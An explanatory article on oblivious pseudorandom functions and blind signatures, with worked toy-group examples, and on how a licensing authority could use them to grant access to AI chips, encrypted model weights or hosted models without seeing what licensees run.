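# Oblivious Pseudorandom Functions and Blind Licensing of AI Compute and Model Weights

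## What a licensing authority would grant, and what it would see

An oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF) is a cryptographic protocol between two parties. One holds a secret, and the other supplies an input. The second party receives a key computed from both, while the first learns neither the input nor the key. Blind signatures are similar in that the signer cannot see the message it signs, but anyone can later check the signature. Both ideas come from outside AI. David Chaum proposed blind signatures in the early 1980s for untraceable digital cash, and web companies now use OPRFs to check passwords against lists of stolen ones and to spare people from repeatedly proving they are human.

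Under blind licensing, an AI authority would use these tools to decide who may run powerful chips, open a model's weights or query a hosted model, without learning what anyone ran. Nobody appears to have published a design for such an authority. The parts exist separately, so the open questions are whether they would work together and what an auditor would lose if they did.

Any such scheme has an issuer, which grants usage rights and holds a secret key $k$; a licensee, which requests a right and uses it; and a verifier, which checks the right when it is used. One organisation can fill two of these roles, and it then sees more than it would in either role alone.

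### Three rights

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme called offline licensing, in which a regulator issues a digital licence for a fixed amount of computational work. The chip meters its own work. Once it has used up the allowance, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator loads a new licence. The regulator is the issuer, the operator is the licensee, and the chip is the verifier.

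A digital signature lets the chip tell a real licence from a forgery. The issuer generates two linked numbers: a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it can share with anyone. It uses the private key to sign a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, but cannot use that key to sign a new one. In offline licensing, the chip stores the issuer's public key in memory that the chip's owner cannot alter, so it can check a licence without contacting anyone. The signed message states the amount of work, a licence number and a device number. Licence numbers count up from zero, and the chip rejects old ones to prevent reuse. The device number stops an operator from unlocking many chips with one licence.

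Those safeguards also make the issuer's records informative. An ordinary log would record the applicant's name, the device, the licence number, the amount of work and the date. The issuer could use it to add up how much computing an operator has licensed and to see when its demand jumped. Large requests for twenty thousand devices in the same week presumably mean a large training run. The log would not show which model the operator trained or on what data.

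The second right concerns weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Weights are a file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run it. A developer who wants to hand over the file but keep control of its use can encrypt it and leave the key with a key server, which acts as issuer. The server does not have to store a separate key for each file. It can keep the single secret $k$ and compute each file's key as $F_k(x)$, where $x$ identifies the file and $F$ is a pseudorandom function (PRF), a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without $k$. The formal definition uses a test. Give an efficient algorithm $D$ a sealed box containing either $F_k$, for a randomly chosen $k$, or a truly random function $R$. Let $D$ feed the box whatever inputs it likes and then output 0 or 1. The function is pseudorandom if, for every such $D$, the gap

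$$\left|\Pr[D^{F_k}=1]-\Pr[D^{R}=1]\right|$$

is negligible. In practice this means that a licensee who has obtained the keys to a thousand files has learned nothing useful about the key to the next.

The server could use a hash of the file as $x$. A hash function turns data of any size into a short fingerprint, often 256 bits long. It involves no secret, so anyone can compute the fingerprint, but with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find two files that share one. Sending the hash instead of the file's name does not keep the request private, because an issuer with a list of known models can hash each of them and look for the match.

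An ordinary key server receives $x$, checks whether the applicant is allowed to have that file, computes $F_k(x)$ and sends it back. Its log records who asked, for which file and when. The server also knows the file's key, and could open the weights itself if it had a copy.

It is less obvious who the verifier is for weights, because decryption itself checks the key, and the wrong key yields noise. But a licensee who decrypts the file on an ordinary machine can keep the plain copy after the licence expires. The usual solution is to decrypt and run the weights in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. The processor proves what is inside by remote attestation. It hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a private key sealed inside the processor. The recipient checks the signature and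 compares the hash with that of the approved software. The verifier is then the machine that loads the model, or the cloud provider that runs the machine. This depends on the private key staying secret. O'Gara and colleagues point out, in discussing checks on a chip's location, that an owner who extracts the key can load it onto another chip and respond from there, and attestation has the same weakness.

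In the third case, a hosted model, the weights never leave the company that runs them. The licensee sends prompts over the network and gets answers back. Today the same firm normally issues and verifies the right to use the model. It gives the customer an API key, effectively a long password, and checks it on every query. Its log typically records the account, the time, the model and the length of the prompt and answer, and often the text too, at least for a while. If an outside authority issued the rights instead, it would know who held them, and the host would know what queries arrived under them. Anyone who could match the two logs would know what the single firm knows now.

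### Four kinds of blindness

"Blind" can mean at least four things for an issuer, and it is easy to promise one and deliver another.

The issuer may be blind to the key it grants, so that it cannot open what the licensee opens, or to the content of the request, so that it does not learn which file or chip the licensee has in mind. A scheme can provide the second kind of blindness without the first. For example, known cryptographic methods let a licensee fetch one key from a server's table of a million file keys without revealing which one, but the server still has every key in the table. An OPRF hides both the input and the output of each request. However, the issuer still holds $k$, so it can compute $F_k(x)$ for any $x$ it guesses, and guessing is not hard if $x$ is a public file name.

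The issuer may also be able to link a grant to its later use. A licensee might obtain a single-use token on Monday and spend it on Thursday. If the issuer is also the host, or if the host shares its records with the issuer, the issuer can match the two events unless the token was built to prevent it. Cryptographers call this protection unlinkability. It matters most for hosted models, because the host sees every use. In the basic design, an offline chip never reports back, but the licence itself provides the link by naming the device.

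The fourth thing an authority might see is the computation itself. A body that only issues keys never sees it, with or without an OPRF, because the work happens on somebody else's machine. Blind issuance hides the key, the request and the link, but it does not hide the computation from the host or cloud provider, who may see it. A licensee gains little from a perfectly blind issuer if it then sends its secrets to a host that keeps every prompt. An authority can also choose to go beyond issuing keys and collect reports on the computation. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that sign measurements of their own activity for a regulator, and some of the checks they discuss would go as far as confirming which datasets a developer used.

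None of the four hides who is asking. The issuer normally has to know that in order to decide whether the applicant qualifies.

### The public-key mathematics underneath

Most practical OPRFs and blind signatures rely on elliptic curves or RSA, the same public-key mathematics that secures much of the internet. In early December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at both companies, testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement named no algorithm, described no immediate threat to the public, and excluded the new post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute.

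Days earlier the US National Security Agency (NSA) had told operators of sensitive government systems to move quickly to those standards. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, quotes a passage of the advisory that lists methods to look out for, including most elliptic curves, the signature scheme EdDSA and pairing-based cryptography. The passage lists only public-key methods, not hash functions or ordinary PRFs. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are likely broken or much weaker than people thought, and that RSA and the larger curve P-384 might serve as a stopgap. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and large RSA keys. The same choices would therefore appear with or without a new attack, and the public wording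 doesn't show whether there is one.

The danger for a licensing authority is that anyone who could work out the issuer's private key from its public key could forge licences. A web service can replace a weak key in an afternoon, but a chip cannot if the issuer's public key was written into unalterable memory at the factory. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports an NSA warning that buying systems without quantum-resistant protection could mean costly hardware replacement later.

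### Licensing in December 2026

Governments have begun to control access to AI models, so far by decree and negotiation. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. These are models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold set through classified tests. The government would also help choose the partners. The order explicitly does not authorise any mandatory licensing.

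Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which made them unavailable to the public until July 1. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. It objected that such a process should not become the long-term default. Also on June 26, according to the geopolitical analysts at Stratfor, Anthropic said that the Commerce Department had cleared Mythos 5 for a small set of government-approved organisations.

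Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, has made the fullest case that this amounts to licensing. His Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), calls it a de facto licensing system and notes that the government has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot tell which models it covers. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the steps together create a licence, though no single step does, because a company that has watched a competitor lose its product will treat a request as mandatory. That seems right about the effect, despite the order's disclaimer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same view in June. Congress may still make the system formal. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The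 strongest AI bills yet*, report that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. It was still a bill in early December.

All of this concerns permission to release a model, or a place on a list of approved users. No public authority appears to issue the cryptographic usage rights described above, blind or otherwise. O'Gara and colleagues describe research on hardware licences for AI as nascent. The nearest deployed example they give is Intel On Demand, a commercial scheme which sells customers licences to unlock functions already built into a chip.

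### Why ask for a blind issuer, and why refuse one

The plainest reason for a licensee to want blind licensing is to protect trade secrets. A competitor who saw even the modest log of a chip-licensing office would learn when a laboratory began its next big run and roughly how big it was, and could learn from a key server's log which models a company was trying out. Logs also get stolen. The NSA warned in December that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt once they can, so encrypting a log may only delay them from reading it. Blind licensing keeps this information out of the issuer's records, so thieves can't get it from there.

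People would probably argue for blind licensing first as a protection against political pressure, but it helps less there than one might hope. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or that holds back one company's model and lets a competitor's through. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, worries that a government that can block a laboratory's revenue can extract concessions. In each case the official relies on knowing the applicant's name or on the power to refuse, and a blind issuer keeps both. It does lose the ability to punish a licensee for what the licensee runs. That protection might matter a great deal to a newspaper or an opposition campaign, but it does not replace published rules and a right of appeal.

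Governments have their own reasons to refuse blind licensing. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the June action against Fable as a ban on its use by foreigners, so access depended on who the user was. A blind issuer can check the applicant's nationality but not who ends up using the right, and the buyer can resell a token that nobody can trace back. Chips raise the same difficulty. Hashim and colleagues describe congressional hearings in the first week of December over the diversion of Nvidia chips to China, at which Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed the company's chief executive on whether he had counted every chip shipped to one customer. Legislators worried about diversion want serial numbers. They also want to see more of what happens inside AI companies, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the House, would place government evaluators there. An authority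 that cannot read its own grants would also have less information to give an auditor when something goes wrong.

A government might think differently about an issuer it did not control. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how licences should be issued, but suggest that researchers design systems in which several parties provide them jointly, for use in multilateral agreements. Each state's laboratories would then send requests to a body its rivals partly controlled, and no state seems likely to agree to that if its rivals could read the requests.

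## How an oblivious pseudorandom function makes a key its issuer never sees

An ordinary key server has to learn $x$ before it can compute $F_k(x)$. In 1997 Moni Naor and Omer Reingold published a pseudorandom function whose algebra was simple enough for two parties to compute it together without one revealing $x$ or the other revealing $k$. Their method was slow because the number of message rounds grew with the length of $x$. In *Keyword Search and Oblivious Pseudorandom Functions* (2005), Freedman, Ishai and colleagues gave such protocols their present name and used them to search a database privately. The server encrypts each record under a key computed from the record's keyword and sends the client the whole encrypted database. The client then obtains the key for one keyword without the server learning which keyword it was. A key server for model weights could work in much the same way,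 with files in place of records.

*SoK* (Casacuberta, Hesse and Lehmann, 2022), a survey of the field, sorts OPRFs into four families by their underlying function. The most important family in practice is hashed Diffie-Hellman. *Round-Optimal Password-Protected Secret Sharing and T-PAKE in the Password-Only model* (Jarecki, Kiayias and Krawczyk, 2014) gave it a verifiable form, as part of a system that lets people recover a secret from several servers with only a password. Programmers follow a later specification, RFC 9497, *Oblivious Pseudorandom Functions (OPRFs) Using Prime-Order Groups* (Davidson, Faz-Hernandez and colleagues).

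### The exchange

The protocol runs in a group, which here means a set of numbers with a multiplication that never leads outside the set. Real systems use points on an elliptic curve and have roughly $2^{256}$ elements to work with. A group of eleven is enough to show the steps. Multiply whole numbers modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after division by 23. The successive powers of 3 are then

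$$3,\ 9,\ 4,\ 12,\ 13,\ 16,\ 2,\ 6,\ 18,\ 8,\ 1,$$

after which the list starts again. These eleven numbers are the group. Because the powers repeat every eleven steps, exponents matter only modulo 11.

Raising a number to a power is quick. Finding $k$ from $3^k$ is the discrete logarithm problem. In the small group you can look up $k$ in the list, but in a large, well-chosen group no published method finds it in a feasible time on an ordinary computer.

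The function itself uses two hash functions:

$$F_k(x)=H\big(x,\;H'(x)^k\big).$$

The inner one, $H'$, turns the input $x$ into a group element. The outer one, $H$, turns the result into a string of random-looking bits that can serve as an encryption key. To compute the function without showing $x$ to the issuer, the two parties do the following.

1. The licensee picks a random blinding factor $r$ and sends $a=H'(x)^r$.
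2. The issuer raises what it receives to its secret power and returns $b=a^k$.
3. The licensee computes $b^{1/r}$, where $1/r$ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by $r$ (modulo 11 in the example). This removes the blinding, since $\big(H'(x)^{rk}\big)^{1/r}=H'(x)^k$.
4. The licensee hashes $x$ together with the result and has its key.

Suppose $H'(x)=3$, the issuer's secret is $k=7$ and the licensee picks $r=5$. The licensee sends $a=3^5=243\equiv 13 \pmod{23}$, and the issuer returns $b=13^7\equiv 9 \pmod{23}$. The inverse of 5 modulo 11 is 9, because $5\times 9=45=4\times 11+1$, so the licensee computes $9^9\equiv 2 \pmod{23}$. This matches $H'(x)^k$, since $3^7=2187=95\times 23+2$. The key is $H(x,2)$. The issuer sees only 13 and 9, not the input 3 or the output 2.

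Both sides need to check that what they receive belongs to the group. The number 22, which equals $-1$ modulo 23, does not. A licensee who sent 22 as its request would get back $(-1)^k$, which is 22 if $k$ is odd and 1 if $k$ is even, and would learn whether the secret $k$ is odd or even. In the 2014 protocol, the issuer refuses any $a$ outside the group. Davidson and colleagues also require each side to reject the number 1, which stays 1 when raised to any power.

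### Why the request fits every input

Now suppose the issuer keeps the number 13 and has unlimited computing power to work out what the licensee asked for. It finds that $3^5=13$. It also finds that $4^9=13$, so the licensee could just as well have started from an input with $H'(x)=4$ and picked $r=9$. In fact each element of the group except 1 leads to 13 for exactly one choice of $r$:

| $H'(x)$ | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 18 |
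|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ | 7 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 3 |

Every value of $r$ from 1 to 10 appears once, and the licensee chose among them with equal probability, so every possible input had a one in ten chance of producing 13. An issuer that thought one input twice as likely as another before seeing the 13 should still think so afterwards. More computing power would not help the issuer, because the message contains no information about $x$.

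The issuer learns nothing more from its own reply, since it computed that reply from $a$. It also cannot tell which output the licensee obtained. With $H'(x)=4$ and $r=9$, the reply would still have been 9, but the licensee would have raised it to the power 5 and got 8, which is $4^7$. Davidson and colleagues call this property unconditional input secrecy. They point out that even if the issuer learns some licensee's $x$ years later, it still cannot tell which of its old requests was for $x$.

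This protection depends on the licensee choosing a fresh, truly random $r$ for each request. A licensee that reused $r=5$ for the same input would send 13 again, and the issuer would see that someone had repeated a request. If the licensee used the same $r$ for two different inputs, an issuer able to solve discrete logarithms could rule out most pairs of inputs, since the same $r$ must have produced both messages. A faulty random number generator in the licensee's software could therefore remove a protection that no amount of computation could otherwise break.

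The counting argument also covers only the message. In *Game Changer*, Friedrichs, Lehmann and Özbay (2025) arranged the field's definitions of OPRF security into a hierarchy and found that neither this protocol nor a simpler version meets their strongest definition of privacy. They took this as a sign that cryptographers understand the standard guarantees less well than they might expect. The finding does not change the table above, but a designer who wants more than hidden messages should check which definition the application needs.

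### Proving which key the issuer used

The four steps don't stop the issuer from answering with a different exponent. The licensee would then get a useless key and might never recover anything it encrypted with that key. An issuer could also secretly use different exponents for different licensees so that it could recognise them later.

In some OPRFs, a server can also learn bits of the input by using a dishonest exponent. The Naor-Reingold function uses a separate piece of the key for each bit of $x$ and multiplies only the pieces for 1 bits into the exponent. Jarecki and colleagues describe a server that alters one of these pieces and then watches whether the user succeeds. If the user still succeeds, that bit of the input must have been 0. A key server could do the same to a licensee by watching whether the licensee's model loads. The Diffie-Hellman function does not have this weakness,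 because a wrong $k$ spoils the result for every input.

The verifiable form of the protocol makes the issuer prove that it used the right exponent. The issuer first publishes a group element $g$ and the public key $y=g^k$. With each answer, it proves that the same exponent takes $g$ to $y$ and $a$ to $b$, without revealing that exponent. In the small group, let $g=4$, so that $y=4^7=8$. The request and answer are still $a=13$ and $b=9$.

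The issuer picks a random number $t$, say 6, and computes $g^t=2$ and $a^t=6$. It hashes these two values together with $g$, $y$, $a$ and $b$ to get a number $w$. Suppose $w=3$. It then computes

$$s=t+wk=6+3\times 7=27,$$

which is 5 modulo 11, and sends $w$ and $s$ with its answer. The licensee uses them to rebuild the two values it has not seen. It calculates $g^s/y^w=12/6=2$ and $a^s/b^w=4/16=6$ (division modulo 23 means multiplying by the inverse, and a quarter is 6 because $4\times 6=24$). It hashes the same list and checks that it gets 3.

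An issuer that had answered with a different exponent $k'$ would need one number $s$ to satisfy both $s=t_1+wk$ and $s=t_2+wk'$. This is possible only if $w=(t_2-t_1)/(k-k')$. The issuer has to choose $t_1$ and $t_2$ before the hash determines $w$, so each attempt succeeds with probability $1/11$ in the small group and about $1/2^{252}$ in the smallest group of the specification. The proof also does not reveal $k$, because the random $t$ masks it in $s$.

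The proof consists of only two numbers, and an issuer answering many requests at once can cover them all with a single proof of the same size. Even so, Jarecki, Kiayias and colleagues dropped it in *Highly-Efficient and Composable Password-Protected Secret Sharing* (2016), which reduced each side's main work to roughly one exponentiation per server. They suggested asking for proofs only after something had gone wrong. This might suit a key server for weights, where a licensee would notice a wrong key because the file would fail to decrypt. It would be a poor choice where licensees fear secret marking, because a marked key can still work. The proof shows only that the issuer used the key matching $y$, so licensees also have to make sure that they all hold the same $y$.

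### One answer, one output

The protocol must also protect the issuer. Its inner hash stops a licensee from combining answers to get outputs it never requested. If the protocol instead used group elements directly as inputs, a licensee with the answers $3^7=2$ and $4^7=8$ could multiply them to get 16, which is $12^7$, the output for $3\times 4=12$. With the hash, the licensee can still compute $12^7$, but in a large group it has no way to find an input that hashes to 12, so the number is of no use to it.

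More generally, the issuer wants $q$ answers to yield at most $q$ outputs. Nobody has proved this from first principles. The security proof relies on the one-more gap Diffie-Hellman assumption, which imagines an attacker with the following resources: $g$ and $g^k$, a list of random group elements $g_1,\dots,g_N$, and $Q$ uses of a machine that raises any element to the power $k$. It also has a second machine that tests whether two pairs of elements share the same exponent, and this one it can use as often as it likes. With $Q$ uses it can obviously get the $k$th powers of $Q$ elements on the list. The assumption is that for every efficient attacker the probability

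$$\Pr\big[\text{the attacker outputs } (g_{j},\,g_{j}^{\,k}) \text{ for } Q+1 \text{ different elements of the list}\big]$$

is negligible.

The 2014 security definition expresses this as a count of tickets. The count goes up by one whenever the issuer answers and down by one whenever somebody computes an output, and it can never fall below zero. A blind issuer can therefore count its answers to get an upper limit on the number of different keys that others have obtained through the protocol.

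The limit is weaker for licensing than it may look. A ticket is not tied to a particular input, so a licensee entitled to one key can use its ticket on any $x$. For that reason, the specification includes a variant in which both sides also see a public tag, such as a month. The limit also applies only to different outputs, so a licensee that has obtained a key can load it onto a hundred machines unless something else prevents it.

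Davidson and colleagues cite a proof by Tyagi and others that the assumption holds if a version of the discrete logarithm problem is hard, provided the attacker only combines group elements in the ordinary algebraic ways. They also report that the 2014 proof covers a single issuer key and one request at a time, and that nobody had published an analysis of their version with several keys or with batches when they wrote the specification. A licensing authority would probably want both, since it would replace its key from time to time and issue rights by the hundred.

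Answering requests also weakens the issuer's secret a little. An attacker can send each reply back as its next request and collect $a^k$, $a^{k^2}$, $a^{k^3}$ and so on, and this chain makes $k$ easier to find. Normally, finding a discrete logarithm in a group of $2^{256}$ elements takes about the square root of that number of steps, or $2^{128}$, which cryptographers call 128 bits of security. After $Q$ requests the best known attacks save a factor of about $\sqrt{Q}$, and the security falls to

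$$128-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 Q \text{ bits}.$$

A million requests, about $2^{20}$, reduce security by 10 bits, to 118. A trillion reduce it to 108. To reduce it to 100, an attacker would have to make $2^{56}$ requests, which would take more than two thousand years at a million a second. This poses little threat to an issuer that knows its applicants and limits how often each can ask. The issuer can also choose a larger group such as P-384, or change its key, although a key server for weights would then have to replace the key to every file. These figures assume that the group provides 128 bits of security to begin with. If Valsorda is right that 256-bit curves are much weaker than people thought, that weakness is a bigger concern than the loss from repeated requests.

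### The issuer can still work out the key

The issuer does not see the key during the exchange, but it holds $k$, so it can derive the key for any $x$ it knows or guesses. It hashes $x$, raises the result to the power $k$ and hashes again, without involving the licensee. In the small example, it would compute $3^7=2$. The specification by Davidson and colleagues includes this calculation as a function called Evaluate, because some applications need it.

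The key therefore stays secret from the issuer only if the issuer can't guess $x$. Suppose each file's $x$ is its fingerprint and the files are a million models on a public list. The issuer could compute the keys to all of them in minutes on a laptop. It would still not know which licensee had asked for which file, because the old requests are equally consistent with every file. But it could open any encrypted copy it obtained, and so could anyone who stole $k$ or a government that forced the issuer to hand it over. If a licensee later revealed its output, the issuer could also find the matching file on the list.

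To prevent this, $x$ must contain something the issuer cannot guess. A developer could pick a random secret $\sigma$ and use the fingerprint and $\sigma$ together as the input. The secret must be long, because one processor core can make roughly ten thousand guesses a second, enough to try every six-digit code for a given file in under two minutes. If $\sigma$ is 128 random bits, the issuer would need $2^{128}$ guesses, so holding $k$ would not be enough to recover the key.

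However, everyone who needs the same file key needs the same secret $\sigma$, so the developer has to send it to all of them. If one licensee passes it to the issuer, the others lose their protection too. Single-use tokens avoid this problem because their $x$ can be a random number that the licensee generates and keeps secret until it uses the token.

Passwords raise the same problem because they are usually easy to guess, and the 2014 paper offers another way to deal with it. In its scheme, a user splits a secret among several servers, each with its own key. Recovering the secret takes $t+1$ servers, and any $t$ of them together cannot test guesses offline. Several governments or institutions could divide an issuer's power in the same way, so that no single one could derive the keys to known files, though enough of them acting together still could.

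### What a quantum computer would and would not break

An attacker with a large quantum computer could solve discrete logarithms, and so compute $k$ from the issuer's public key $y=g^k$, or from one request and its answer if the issuer publishes no such key. The attacker could then produce keys and tokens without the issuer and decrypt every file whose $x$ they could guess, including copies they had stored years before. They still could not decrypt a file whose $x$ contained a long random secret, because computing the file's key requires $x$ as well as $k$.

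Past requests would stay hidden. The number 13 is consistent with ten different inputs no matter what kind of computer examines it, and the same is true of the messages in a real system, provided the licensee chose its blinding factors properly. A conventional attack on elliptic curves, such as the one some readers suspected was behind the NSA's December advisory, would also take away the issuer's control of its licences but leave the licensees' past requests private.

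Replacing the Diffie-Hellman version is harder than replacing an ordinary signature scheme. An OPRF built only from a hash function would avoid the public-key methods the advisory lists, but *Minicrypt PRFs Do Not Admit Black-Box Oblivious Evaluations* (Barnum, Hajiabadi and colleagues, 2025) proves that such an OPRF cannot be secure if the issuer chooses a key and answers without limit. Every answer from a function that uses only an idealised hash reveals something about $k$, and after a bounded number of answers a dishonest client can in effect recover it. The two alternatives are a function with the algebraic structure of public-key cryptography, or a resource-intensive general method by which two parties compute the hash function's inner workings step by step. The paper also gives a construction that is safe for a fixed number of requests, with a key whose length grows in proportion to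 that number. This could perhaps suit an authority that retired each key after, say, ten thousand grants.

Verifiable OPRFs that are thought to resist quantum computers now exchange far less data than they did a few years ago. The first verifiable design based on lattices, from 2021, needed more than 128 gigabytes. *LeOPaRd*, by Esgin, Steinfeld and colleagues, reduced the total to about 136 kilobytes, 10 of which the parties exchange only once. At that size, the security level is 90 to 95 bits and depends on a hardness assumption that the paper itself introduces. For comparison, the Diffie-Hellman version exchanges 128 bytes, including its proof, in the smallest group of the specification.

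In lattice schemes of this type, the issuer adds a little random noise to each answer to protect its key, and the licensee rounds the noise away. Anyone who collects many answers for the same $x$ can average out the noise and find the key. The 136-kilobyte version therefore allows only 65,536 requests for any one input, while a version that allows about four billion needs roughly 180 kilobytes. In licensing, a popular model could easily exceed the lower limit if all its users derived the same file key. A blind issuer could not count the requests for each model, so it would have to assume that all requests were for the same one and apply the limit to their total, or use the larger version.

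In *Gold OPRF*, Yang, Benhamouda and colleagues raise $k+x$ to a public power modulo a prime, so the secret is in the base instead of the exponent. In their implementation, a single key took 774 kilobytes and 0.57 seconds over a simulated long-distance network when only the licensee might cheat. Protecting against cheating by either side raised this to 970 kilobytes and 1.1 seconds. Most of that is preparation that many requests can share, and in very large batches the data per key fell to between 100 bytes and 1.9 kilobytes. The strongest form of security in the paper requires a further 899 kilobytes, which a batch can also share. Aranha, van Baarsen and colleagues (2026) have since published another protocol that withstands cheating by either side, in *A Maliciously-Secure Post-Quantum OPRF from Crypto Dark Matter*. It is faster than Gold once the preparation is done, and more efficient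 overall for small batches.

*Pool* (Davidson, Deo and Tremblay Thibault, 2025) has the lowest figure for a single request, at 11.9 kilobytes and less than two milliseconds of computing once the preparation is done, but it assumes that both parties follow the protocol and only try to learn what they can from the messages. A licensing authority can hardly assume that of its applicants, since some of them would gain a great deal by extracting $k$.

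For model weights, none of this overhead looks prohibitive. Another megabyte for the key is negligible to a licensee downloading several hundred gigabytes of weights, though a service that issues tokens by the million would have to work in batches. The bigger concern is that the mathematics is new. While designing their own scheme, Esgin and colleagues found flaws in the security proofs of two earlier lattice OPRFs and suggested repairs. Another family of designs uses isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves, and at least one of those proposals rested on an assumption that later turned out to be false. Pedersen (2026), in *Threshold Oblivious Pseudorandom Functions from Isogeny Group Actions*, describes a verifiable isogeny-based version that is twice as fast as the previous best of its kind and that several servers can run jointly. An issuer made up of several states might therefore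 one day have a quantum-resistant option too.

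## Opening encrypted model weights with an oblivious key server

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and IBM already run key servers for their customers' stored files, and an authority that wanted to control model weights could copy their design. A customer picks a random data key, encrypts a file with it and sends the data key to the server. The server encrypts the data key under its own master key and returns the result, called a wrap. The customer stores the wrap beside the encrypted file and deletes the data key. To read the file later, the customer sends the wrap to the server, which decrypts it and returns the data key.

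The server therefore handles every data key in readable form. Jarecki, Krawczyk and Resch (2019), in *Updatable Oblivious Key Management for Storage Systems*, point out that a dishonest administrator, careless logging, or any device that decrypts the network traffic along the way can expose a key. The server can also recognise a wrapped key when it comes back, and so track each file over time. Changing the master key is slow because every wrapped key has to return to the server, and the old master key has to stay in use until they all have.

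### Two oblivious key servers

In the basic scheme that Jarecki and colleagues propose, the server holds an OPRF secret $k$ in place of a master key, and the key to a file is $F_k(x)$, where $x$ is the file's name. The client gets the key through the blinded exchange, once to encrypt the file and again each time it reads the file. The client should ask the server to prove that it used the right $k$ before encrypting anything.

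Their updatable scheme suits weights better, because a developer can encrypt a model without contacting the authority. The authority publishes a group element $g$ and its public key $y=g^k$. The developer picks a random number $s$, encrypts the weights under the key $H(y^s)$ and stores $w=g^s$ at the top of the file. Anyone can download the file, but opening it takes the authority's help:

1. The licensee reads $w$ from the file, picks a random $r$ and sends $w^r$.
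2. The authority checks that the licensee holds a valid licence and returns $w^{rk}$.
3. The licensee raises the reply to the power $1/r$, which leaves $w^k$, and hashes it to get the file key.

This is the developer's key, because

$$w^k=(g^s)^k=(g^k)^s=y^s.$$

In the small group of numbers modulo 23, take $g=4$, $k=7$ and $y=8$ as before. A developer who picks $s=3$ stores $w=4^3\equiv 18$ and encrypts under $H(6)$, since $8^3\equiv 6$. A licensee who picks $r=5$ sends the authority $18^5\equiv 3$ and receives $3^7\equiv 2$, and these are the only two values the authority sees in the exchange. The inverse of 5 modulo 11 is 9, so the licensee computes $2^9\equiv 6$ and gets the key $H(6)$.

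The key server needs no separate proof that it answered honestly, because only the right exponent gives a key that opens the file. Jarecki and colleagues also prove that $q$ answers open at most $q$ files, under a slightly stronger assumption than the usual one for this kind of OPRF. The proof covers an attacker who decides at the start of each period whether to break into the key server or the file store. They leave open whether it also covers an attacker who decides later, based on what has happened so far.

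An oblivious key server is fast enough for licensing model weights. On one core of a server processor, a client in the basic scheme took 0.40 milliseconds to get a key and check the proof, or 0.21 without the check. In the updatable scheme, encrypting took 0.02 milliseconds and decrypting 0.16, not counting the bulk encryption of the file itself. A rented eight-core machine answered 32,094 requests a second over connections that stayed open. With a new connection for every request, the rate fell to 6,349. Nearly all the time went on setting up connections, since the same machine could serve a plain web page only 6,462 times a second that way. A hundred thousand licensees who each loaded a model every hour would send fewer than thirty requests a second.

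Jarecki and colleagues also tested three commercial hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices for holding keys, and found that all three could do the server's calculation. An authority could therefore keep $k$ in equipment it can buy today. The measurements used P-256, one of the 256-bit curves that Valsorda now suspects are weak. A larger curve would be slower but still be easily fast enough for opening model weights.

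### Replacing the authority's secret

Anyone who steals $k$ can open files without a licence, so the authority will want to replace it from time to time. To change from $k$ to $k'$, it computes the factor

$$\Delta=\frac{k}{k'}$$

and sends it to whoever stores the files. The store replaces each $w$ with $w'=w^{\Delta}$, and the new secret then produces the old result:

$$(w')^{k'}=w^{\Delta k'}=w^k.$$

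If the authority in the example changes its secret from 7 to 2, then $\Delta=7/2\equiv 9 \pmod{11}$. The stored value becomes $18^9\equiv 12$, and $12^2\equiv 6$ as before. The authority can erase the old secret immediately. The update takes about 0.07 milliseconds per file, whatever the file's size. In *Klutshnik*, an open-source prototype of the scheme, an update changes only the 32 bytes of $w$. Its developers describe the prototype as early alpha software, unfit for serious use.

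A licensee that had already downloaded several hundred gigabytes of weights would need only the new $w$. The store should send $w$ but keep $\Delta$ secret, because a thief with the old $k$ could use $\Delta$ to compute the new $k$.

Rotation protects published weights less than it protects private files. Jarecki and colleagues designed it so that a thief with the old secret learns nothing from the updated files. That helps a company that stores its files privately, because the thief may never have seen the old versions. If a developer has put encrypted weights on a public website, the thief already has the old $w$ and can open everything published before the change. Only models released afterwards are safe. The file key also stays the same, $H(6)$ in the example, so a licensee that has kept it can open the updated file without asking anyone. To shut that licensee out, the developer would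 have to encrypt the weights again with a new key, and the old file would still be in circulation.

### When the client is the one to restrain

The authority in this scheme sees who makes requests, when, and how often, but not which file the licensee opens. The number of requests depends on whether the licensee stores the key. A licensee that stores it makes only one request, while one that fetches it whenever a machine restarts also reveals those restarts.

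Jarecki and colleagues considered clients who store their own data and have no reason to leak it. Licensing must also restrict the client, because nothing described so far stops a licensee from keeping or copying the key or the decrypted weights. A file key is only 32 bytes long, so it is easy to share, and anyone who receives it can open the encrypted file. An ordinary key server can't prevent this either, but after a leak it could list the customers who had opened that model, while a blind server could list only the customers who had opened any model at all.

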